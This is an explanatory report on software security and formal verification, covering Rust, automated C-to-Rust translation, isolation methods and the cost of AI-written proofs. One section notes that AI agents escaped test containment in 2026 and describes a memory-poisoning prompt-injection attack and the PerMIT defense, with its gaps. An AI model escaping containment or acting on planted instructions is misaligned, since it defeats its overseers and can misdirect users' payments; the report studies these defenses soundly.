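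Vander Stoep adds that Google's developers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and that Rust reviews take 25% less time. Google has also replaced the C version of Binder, the driver through which Android programs communicate, with a Rust version. Phoronix's *Google's C Binder Driver Removed With Rust Binder Ready* reports that Linux 7.4 drops the C version and that the Rust one will run on "a few billion devices".

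Rust's memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of flaw. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) describes a project that used AI agents to search popular Rust software for flaws and confirmed 63 by triggering each one. They include crashes, extreme slowdowns on certain inputs, and ordinary logic errors. Two were in Chromium's Rust code for processing images.

### Translating old C code

Writing only new code in Rust leaves flaws in existing code for attackers to exploit, but rewriting everything by hand isn't realistic. In a conference keynote, Wallach (2026) called a full rewrite of old C software "too expensive" today. DARPA's *TRACTOR* (Translating All C to Rust) describes a programme that aims to automate the translation and match the quality of a skilled Rust developer's code.

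*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes the tool that Intel built for the programme. Ordinary software picks one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that others depend on, and a language model translates it from C to Rust. The compiler rejects any translation that contains unsafe code. If tests are available, the tool connects the new Rust code to the remaining C code, runs the tests and tries again if one fails.

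In their largest experiment, they translated a command-line program based on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, without using its tests. About 112,000 lines of C became 116,000 lines of safe Rust. They translated the program in some 4,600 pieces at 55 cents each, for a total of about $2,500, or two cents a line.

The result compiled, but several commands crashed immediately. One comparison always returned false because it checked whether two items had the same memory address instead of the same content. The model had also left some file operations empty, which the compiler accepted. A developer with an AI assistant fixed these faults in eight hours, and the model use cost another $6.50. Git's "blame" command then gave exactly the right output on one large repository.

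Memory safety was easy to establish because the compiler could check it. Nobody has shown that the translated program does everything the original did. A comparison that is always false could disable a security check in another program. On 80 smaller test projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, GPT-5.4's translations passed every test for 70 projects and Claude Sonnet 4.6's for 75. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026), from the laboratory that evaluates the programme's tools, still describes human judgment as essential. Firmware is harder because code that controls hardware directly can't be entirely safe Rust.

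### Confining a program that nobody trusts

Isolation doesn't require anyone to rewrite the program. A kernel gives each program a list of the memory and channels it may use. The processor checks every memory access against tables that only the kernel can change. If the kernel enforces these permissions correctly, two properties hold for the confined program D:

*Integrity: whatever D does, data that D has no permission to change stays the same.*

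*Confidentiality: if two situations differ only in data that D has no permission to read, D behaves the same way in both.*

D must also be unable to give itself new permissions. Together, these conditions mean that D can affect or learn from the rest of the system only through the channels it was given.

The proof holds for every program D, even if D is millions of lines long, full of bugs or written by the attacker. A verified kernel of about 10,000 lines can therefore protect a system that nobody could verify as a whole. The seL4 team proved properties of this kind for their kernel, apart from timing leaks, and DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* credits seL4 with "the highest assurance of isolation between applications".

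**WebAssembly** can confine a library inside a larger program. Developers compile the library to a simple instruction set in which its memory is one long array. Every read or write uses a position in that array, so the library can't refer to anything outside it. It also can't open a file or use the network unless the surrounding program provides a function for it. An overflow can still damage the library's own data. Firefox has confined several libraries this way since 2021, including libexpat, the XML library in which Claude found a buffer overflow.

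**CHERI**, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, puts the limits into pointers. A normal pointer holds only an address, but a CHERI pointer, called a capability, also records which memory it may reach and whether it may read or write there. Programs can narrow these limits but never widen them, and a hidden mark lets the processor detect forged capabilities. In the picture viewer, the pointer to the 64-byte title space would cover only those 64 bytes, so the processor would stop the copy at the 65th. Much existing C code needs only small changes, but it has to run on new processors. The operating system also has to do extra work to prevent the use of freed memory.

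| Measure | What it limits | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | Memory errors in safe code | The compiler, the standard library and other unsafe code |
| Verified kernel | What each program can reach | The processor and whoever sets the permissions |
| WebAssembly | What a library can reach inside a program | The WebAssembly compiler and every function the program provides |
| CHERI | What each pointer can reach | The processor and the code that hands out the first capabilities |

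### An image decoder in a box

Suppose a messaging app runs an unverified image decoder in an isolated compartment. The decoder has one input channel for a compressed picture and one output channel for the picture's width, height and pixels. A stranger sends a picture that exploits a buffer overflow in the decoder, which lets him run his own code there.

He can't read the user's messages, contacts or keys, because the decoder has no permission to. He can't open files, use the network or change the app. But he can still do several things:

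| What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|
| Return a false picture, such as an invoice with his own account number | Very little, though he could also have sent a false invoice as an ordinary picture |
| Crash the decoder or keep it running forever | A time limit and a restart |
| Read or alter other pictures that pass through the same decoder | A fresh decoder for each picture |
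| Signal to another program by using the processor in a pattern | Time protection, where the hardware allows it |
| Send malformed output to attack the app | A careful check in the app |

The app has to check the decoder's output carefully. Suppose the decoder reports a picture of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. The number of pixels is 2^32, which wraps around to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the app reserves memory for 0 pixels and then copies what the decoder sends, the attacker has a buffer overflow in the app, which holds the messages.

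If the app first rejects any width or height above 10,000, their product is at most 100 million and can't wrap around. The app must also check that the decoder sent exactly that many pixels. Developers can prove these few lines of code correct in an afternoon, whereas a proof for the whole decoder would have to cover every detail of a complicated file format.

### Limiting what an AI agent can do

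Developers can treat an AI agent much like the decoder. Nobody can prove which actions the model will request, but ordinary software can control which ones take effect. In 2026, AI agents escaped several test environments built to contain them, so the containing software needs as much scrutiny as the model.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) applies this idea to an agent's long-term memory. An agent that reads a malicious web page may save an instruction from it, such as "send invoices to this address", and follow it weeks later. PerMIT keeps everything from web pages, files and tools in an untrusted store, which is searched by a second model that can't use tools. The main agent sees only a label for each item until a person or an automated verifier approves the exact text.

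The researchers proved two theorems about this design and checked the core of them, for a single user, in Lean. One states that every value the agent passes to a sensitive tool, such as a payment system, is either something the user typed or something the user approved for that tool. The other compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input and the same random choices, but possibly different untrusted content:

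*If Display(ρ₁) = Display(ρ₂), then Behaviour(ρ₁) = Behaviour(ρ₂).*

"Display" covers everything shown at the gate and every decision made there. "Behaviour" covers the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. A difference in the store's hidden text can therefore change the agent's behaviour only if it appears at the gate. This is the same confidentiality property as the kernel's, with an exception for approved content.

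Under the exception, an approval covers a value and a tool, but not a purpose, a time or the other values in the same call. Suppose a user approves an account number for a $20 payment and later types "$5,000" while discussing a holiday. A $5,000 payment to that account would satisfy the theorem, because each value has permission separately. The theorem also holds if the verifier approves a malicious address and the money goes to an attacker.

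Jiang and colleagues tested a set of delayed attacks called Trojan Hippo, and none succeeded with automated verifiers in place. That result depends on the verifiers' judgment, so a cleverer attack might get through. The theorems apply only if the running software follows the modelled interface. The Lean files are available on request, and the researchers plan to release them when the paper is published.

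An agent is harder to confine usefully than a decoder. The decoder needs two channels, while an agent that books travel needs the web, email and a credit card. An attacker who controls the agent can misuse all three without exceeding its permissions. A proof about the enforcement layer is still valid for the agent, but it rules out much less harm.

### Which components to verify first

Five questions help to decide where a full proof is worth the effort:

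- **Exposure:** does the component handle data from strangers? DARPA calls parsers, which interpret incoming files and messages, "trusted gatekeepers" for this reason.
- **Privilege:** what could an attacker reach after taking it over?
- **Reuse:** how many systems would one proof protect?
- **Size:** how long are the code and, above all, its specification?
- **Rate of change:** how often would somebody have to repair the proof? Rust's standard library, for example, has a new release every six weeks.

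Isolation can change which component is most worth verifying. An image decoder is highly exposed and widely reused, but it has almost no privilege once it runs in a compartment. The kernel that enforces the compartment then becomes the better target for verification, because one proof about it limits the damage from every decoder on the machine.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* proposes that funders who want a lower-risk project should choose widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines. It assumes that the effort grows with the square of the code's length, and takes seL4 as its only reference, at 20 person-years for 10,000 lines. The effort for *n* lines is then:

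*person-years = 20 × (n / 10,000)²*

Applied to its five candidates, the formula gives these estimates:

| Codebase | Purpose | Lines | Person-years without AI | With a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Runs virtual machines at Amazon | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| zlib | Compresses data | 55,000 | 605 | 61 |
| libcurl | Transfers data over the internet | 149,000 | 4,440 | 444 |
| KVM | Lets Linux host virtual machines | 150,000 | 4,500 | 450 |
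| SQLite | Stores data inside apps | 156,000 | 4,867 | 487 |

On these figures, verifying even a codebase well under the limit is a huge project. But the square law relates effort to the length of the specification, which hardly grows with the code for a generic property such as "never crashes". If effort grew only in proportion to the length of the code, SQLite would take 312 person-years without AI instead of 4,867.

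The proposal also predates autumn 2026, when Claude proved that the Linux kernel's copy of zlib conforms to its published format. At three dollars a line, which is within the range Ho and colleagues estimate for cryptographic code, proving SQLite correct would cost about $470,000 in model use alone. That figure is probably too low, because a database has no short standard that defines every correct answer.

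The 200,000-line limit is sensible for anyone who wants to prove functional correctness for a whole codebase, but it doesn't help much in choosing which codebase to verify. KVM is the strongest candidate by privilege and reuse, because a flaw there could let one cloud customer reach another's data. Firecracker is already written in Rust, so a proof of memory safety would add less, and it also relies on KVM.

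KVM's line count is misleading, however, because KVM runs inside the Linux kernel and shares its memory. A stray write anywhere in the kernel could corrupt KVM, so a proof about KVM's 150,000 lines would have to assume that the rest of a 40-million-line system works correctly. A proof about a small standalone kernel, or a library in a compartment, would have to assume much less about other code.

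## Why is most software still unverified?

The Linux kernel, the major browsers and the phone operating systems are still almost entirely unverified, and the price of proofs explains only part of this. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says verified software is rare only because people had to write the proofs by hand. If that is right, agents that write proofs for a few dollars a line should soon make it common. Keles thinks they have already made verification mainstream, and points to the many new start-ups and to the developers of AI coding tools who now talk about it.

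### What a million lines would cost

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts the Linux kernel at about 40 million lines and the Chrome browser at about 50 million. An Android phone runs a Linux kernel and many millions of lines of Android's own code, about five million of them in Rust. (No single machine runs all of Linux, because much of it consists of drivers for hardware that the machine doesn't have.)

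| Rate | A million lines | Linux | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 a line, as for AI-written proofs about cryptographic code | $3 million | $120 million | $150 million |
| $350 a line, as for seL4 | $350 million | $14 billion | $17.5 billion |

Google could easily afford $150 million, but the lower rate behind that figure comes from code that has published standards and mostly runs one step at a time, and it appears to leave out the researchers' pay. The figure is also right only if the cost grows in proportion to the amount of code. Linux is about 4,000 times as long as seL4, which took 20 person-years, so verifying Linux by hand would then take 80,000 person-years. If the work grows with the square of the code's length, it would take 320 million.

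The best evidence about more complicated code comes from xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes verifying the xv6 kernel with Claude Code. The kernel has only 6,657 lines, but it includes a file system and runs on eight processor cores at once. The proof is about the kernel's binary and is 1.6 million lines of Rocq long, or about 240 lines for each line of kernel code.

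The researchers paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, or 45 cents a line, and also rented some large machines. The subscription cost, which seems lower than the cost for cryptography, excludes the researchers' own work. If both of them worked 40 hours a week for the project's 102 days, at $100 an hour, their time cost about $117,000, or $18 a line. At that rate, a million lines would cost $18 million and take about 100 person-years. Later projects could take less work per line, because part of the effort went into a reusable framework.

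The agents needed a lot of guidance. For the file system, they wrote specifications about the raw contents of the disk, which became so long that the agents couldn't finish the proofs until the researchers made them define files and directories first. The agents were also bad at deciding which function may use which shared data, and when. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers threw its work away and started again with a clearer goal.

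Near the end, the researchers asked an agent whether the work was finished. It replied that the theorem about surviving a power failure was vacuous, because the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had already recorded this in a long design document, which nobody had read in full. A million lines of code would need about 150 times as much supervision as xv6.

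*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists concurrent software among the kinds that researchers lack the tools to verify. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have verified a small concurrent kernel, but they haven't proved that every program eventually gets to run, or that one program can't obtain another's secret data.

Some requirements of graphical software are also hard to define formally. A proof can establish that a browser never writes outside its memory, but nobody has a formal definition of a page that is easy to read or a button that doesn't mislead people. Metz makes a similar point when he calls software much messier than mathematics.

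Average prices can also understate the cost of the hardest work. *Vero* (2026) tested whether agents can verify whole software projects. The best agent cost $106 per completed project, and the others cost $182 to $464. But the two weakest agents cost the least per specification, about 50 cents, because they proved the easy specifications and left the rest. More than half of the spending is estimated, so only the large differences are meaningful.

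Checking the finished proofs is a smaller problem. It takes 81 minutes for xv6 on a machine with 24 cores and 96 GB of memory. If the time grows in proportion to the code, checking the proofs for a million lines of code would take the same machine about eight days. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the no-crash proofs for 123 libraries at 180 million lines, which would take about six days to check at the same speed. Many machines could share the work in both cases. After the xv6 project was finished, an agent translated the proof into Lean, which halved its length and made checking about five times faster.

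### Small changes break proofs

A proof can fail after a change that doesn't affect what the program does. Suppose the repaired buffer check is a function called *accept*, and its proof begins by replacing that name with the two inequalities it stands for. A programmer then moves the inequalities into a new function, *fits*, and has *accept* call it. The first step of the proof now produces a call to *fits* instead of two inequalities, and the next step fails. Adding the name *fits* to the first step repairs the proof.

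*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) measured how often proofs still work after code is rewritten without changing its behavior. Mandiga and Li made 458 changed versions of small Lean programs, had Lean confirm that each behaved exactly like the original, and checked the old proofs against the new versions. When the change moved code into a new function, human-written proofs still worked 4.3% of the time, and proofs from three specialized AI models still worked 13% to 27% of the time.

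Most of the broken proofs were easy to repair. A standard edit to a single name fixed 51 of the 54 human-written proofs and 58 of the 85 AI-written proofs on which the researchers could try it. The human-written proofs were for very short programs, typically one line long, and their authors hadn't tried to make the proofs last. Larger programs have more proof to repair. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) mentions a library of data structures that needed 8.9 lines of proof for each line of code, and warns that later changes to the code or specification make maintenance even harder.

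A proof about a binary is even more fragile, because recompiling the program can move every address in it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the xv6 kernel 26 times during their project. Half of the updates required changing more than 2,800 lines of specification and proof that tools couldn't regenerate. Few people would agree to do that after every recompile, but an agent typically did it in 35 minutes. The slowest update took 12.2 hours, because the programmers had added a check to the code and the specification also had to change.

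Linux gets a new version every nine or ten weeks, usually with more than 10,000 changes. The xv6 updates took 95 minutes on average. If each change to Linux took as long, ten agents working around the clock could keep up. This estimate is optimistic, because Linux is 6,000 times as long as xv6, and repairs to different parts of the proof could conflict. People would also have to review the new specifications. If only one change in 25 altered a specification, they would have 400 to read for every version.

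Proofs can also break when the program hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for copying memory safely that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover searches for proofs differently and could no longer find all of them. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and had put it off for years. An agent did it in about an hour, using his original article about the proof and a few hints from him. The task suited an agent well because the code already contained its specification and most of the reasoning. Ochem also has an interest in this success, since he works for AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK.

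AI has therefore made maintenance much less of an obstacle, at least when the specification stays the same. Progress is slower when the specification changes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that strengthening an existing specification took longer than any other part of their work, because so many other proofs relied on it.

### Old code

Much old software is hard to verify because nobody can say exactly what it means. A C programmer might try to catch an overflow in the buffer check like this:

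```
if (offset + len < offset) reject();
```

Some C programs check for overflow by adding two signed numbers and testing whether the sum has wrapped around and become negative. But C doesn't define what happens when signed numbers overflow, so a compiler may assume that they never do and remove the check. A tool that follows the C standard can't prove this code safe, even if it has worked for twenty years with one compiler. Linux's developers use a compiler setting that makes signed numbers wrap around, so a proof about standard C would describe a slightly different language from theirs. Proving properties of the compiled binary instead avoids this problem.

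COBOL, a language from 1959 that banks and governments still use, is especially hard to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that nearly every supplier added its own extensions, and that a compiler for the official 1985 version would reject most existing programs. Researchers who tried to define the language formally in the 1990s covered only 40% of it. The people who wrote these programs have often left, leaving nobody who knows which oddities are mistakes and which are rules that a customer relies on. An AI model could translate the programs into a newer language, but proving the translation faithful would require a formal definition of COBOL.

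Many devices also contain closed components, such as the software in a phone's radio chip, whose source code only the manufacturer has. Outsiders could try to prove properties of the binary, but if they found a bug, they would need the manufacturer to fix it and send the new version to users.

### A replacement has to reach people

Verified software only improves security if people use it. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified library for encrypted connections, but few people use it. Programs written for OpenSSL can't switch to it without changes, because it offers a different set of functions. Even Mozilla, which adopted code from HACL\*, another verified library, found that the generated code didn't match its usual style. AI could help by adapting verified code to the interfaces and conventions that programmers expect.

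Verification can't help as much with devices that no longer get updates, such as many older Android phones. An app that includes its own libraries, as Signal does, can still give those users verified ones, but the operating system doesn't change.

Verification can temporarily increase the risk to users who are slow to update. If an attempt to prove a library correct exposes a bug, the library's developers publish a repaired version. Attackers can compare it with the old one to find the bug, and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

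### Who would pay?

Verification still requires people who can design specifications and direct the agents. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a proposal from a non-profit that promotes these methods, names shortages of money, trained people and jobs for them as the bottlenecks. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) suggests letting ordinary programmers ask questions about their code in the language they already use, with the system answering each question with a proof about a model of the program. That would be easier for programmers, but there would be no guarantee that the model matches the program.

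Verification is underfunded partly because companies that don't pay for it still benefit. If one company paid to verify OpenSSL, all its competitors would get the result for free, so each company is better off waiting for another to pay. Making proofs cheaper reduces the bill but doesn't remove the incentive to wait.

Companies that sell their own software have another problem, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 for used cars: buyers can't tell the better product from the worse one. Suppose an ordinary login system costs $10 per customer to supply and a verified one costs $15. Buyers would pay $14 for the ordinary system and $20 for the verified one if they could tell them apart. The verified system would then earn its maker $5 per customer and the ordinary one $4, so verification would pay.

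But the makers of both products promise security in their brochures. If buyers think half the products are verified, they will pay about $17 for either. Makers then earn $2 on the verified system and $7 on the ordinary one. They stop verifying, buyers notice, and the price falls to $14, which no longer covers the cost of the verified system. Even if verification added only 50 cents to the cost, makers could still earn more by leaving it out. Evidence that buyers can check would help, as would a trusted reviewer who checks it for them.

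Customers also bear most of the losses when software fails. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers, which delayed thousands of flights and made hospitals cancel procedures. Software contracts usually limit how much customers can claim for such losses.

A company can also get much of the benefit of verification without finishing it. Tolmach and Klaus describe how the head of Claude Code used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalize part of Anthropic's own software. This produced 16 sets of bug fixes but left the software unverified. Cheaper proof tools may therefore lead to much more of this kind of bug hunting before they lead to many complete proofs.

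### What governments require and fund

In January 2025, several US agencies, including DARPA and the National Security Agency, published *Closing the Software Understanding Gap*. They warned that manufacturers build software much faster than anyone can learn to understand it, and called for a coordinated government effort to catch up. The report was a call to action and didn't oblige any supplier to prove anything. Neither do most of the rules that apply to software:

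| Rule | What it asks for | Is proof required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No known exploitable flaws at the time of sale, security updates (normally for at least five years), and prompt reports of flaws that attackers are using | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation if defective software injures people or destroys their property or personal data, even if its maker wasn't careless | No |
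| US federal purchasing | Since January 2026, each agency decides whether suppliers must state that they follow secure practices | No |
| Aviation software standards | Detailed evidence that the software meets each requirement | No, but proof can replace some tests |
| Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products, at its highest level | Formal specifications and proofs about the design | Yes, but not for the code |

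The Cyber Resilience Act could still change incentives. Under the text adopted in 2024, the duty to report began in September 2026 and most other duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers are responsible for the open-source parts of their products, while volunteers who write such code are largely exempt. This gives manufacturers a reason to help pay for shared libraries. The Act's ban on known flaws also becomes stricter in practice because AI uncovers many more flaws. But manufacturers can comply by finding and patching flaws, which is usually cheaper than proving the software correct.

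The liability directive applies to products sold from December 2026. It mainly protects private individuals, so an airline can't use it to recover money it loses because its computers are down.

Public money has mostly funded research, and getting people to use the results has been harder. Defense News reported in February 2025 that only a few military projects had adopted DARPA's verification tools. Kathleen Fisher said the Pentagon had fallen into "learned helplessness" and spent billions of dollars on repairs after attacks. She also said that project managers tend to wait until the tools solve the whole problem. Through its Capstone programme, DARPA therefore offers to pay part of the cost of using the tools on selected military systems, and plans to publish a guide based on the lessons learned. The US military can require its suppliers to use such tools, so its slow progress suggests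 that other buyers will take longer.

### Attackers don't have to wait

An attacker can use a new AI model on the day it becomes available, and that model may be much more capable than the last. Anthropic regularly tests its models by having them attack about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz through roughly 7,000 entry points. With one attempt per entry point, Claude Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program. Mythos Preview, which came out within months of it, took full control of ten, all fully patched.

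The no-crash proofs also concern OSS-Fuzz projects, so a rough comparison is possible:

| | Attack | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| What Claude did | Attempted to exploit about 7,000 entry points | Proved that 239 entry points can't crash |
| Share of the 7,000 | 100% | About 3% |
| When it affects users | As soon as an attacker has such a model | When they install the repaired version |

The two projects may count entry points slightly differently. The comparison is also unfair to the defenders in that an attempted attack takes much less work than a proof, and only ten attempts led to full control. But defenders don't know in advance which entry points will give an attacker full control.

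If the number of proven entry points doubled every year, covering all 7,000 would take about five years, or two and a half if it doubled every six months. There is only one large project so far, so nobody knows the real rate. Covering all 7,000 would still leave all the software outside OSS-Fuzz to verify.

Installing verified software adds a delay that can be short or very long. Mozilla added verified code from HACL\* to Firefox in 2017, the same year researchers presented it, and most users got it automatically. People still use the seL4 kernel mainly in a few specialized, safety-critical systems, seventeen years after its first proof. This is because Mozilla could replace one small component without asking its users to do anything, whereas adopting a new kernel often means rebuilding everything that runs on it.

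Defenders also benefit before a proof is finished. The bugs that Claude repaired while working on the 239 proofs are gone for anyone who updates. For the next few years, such repairs will probably protect more people than the proofs.
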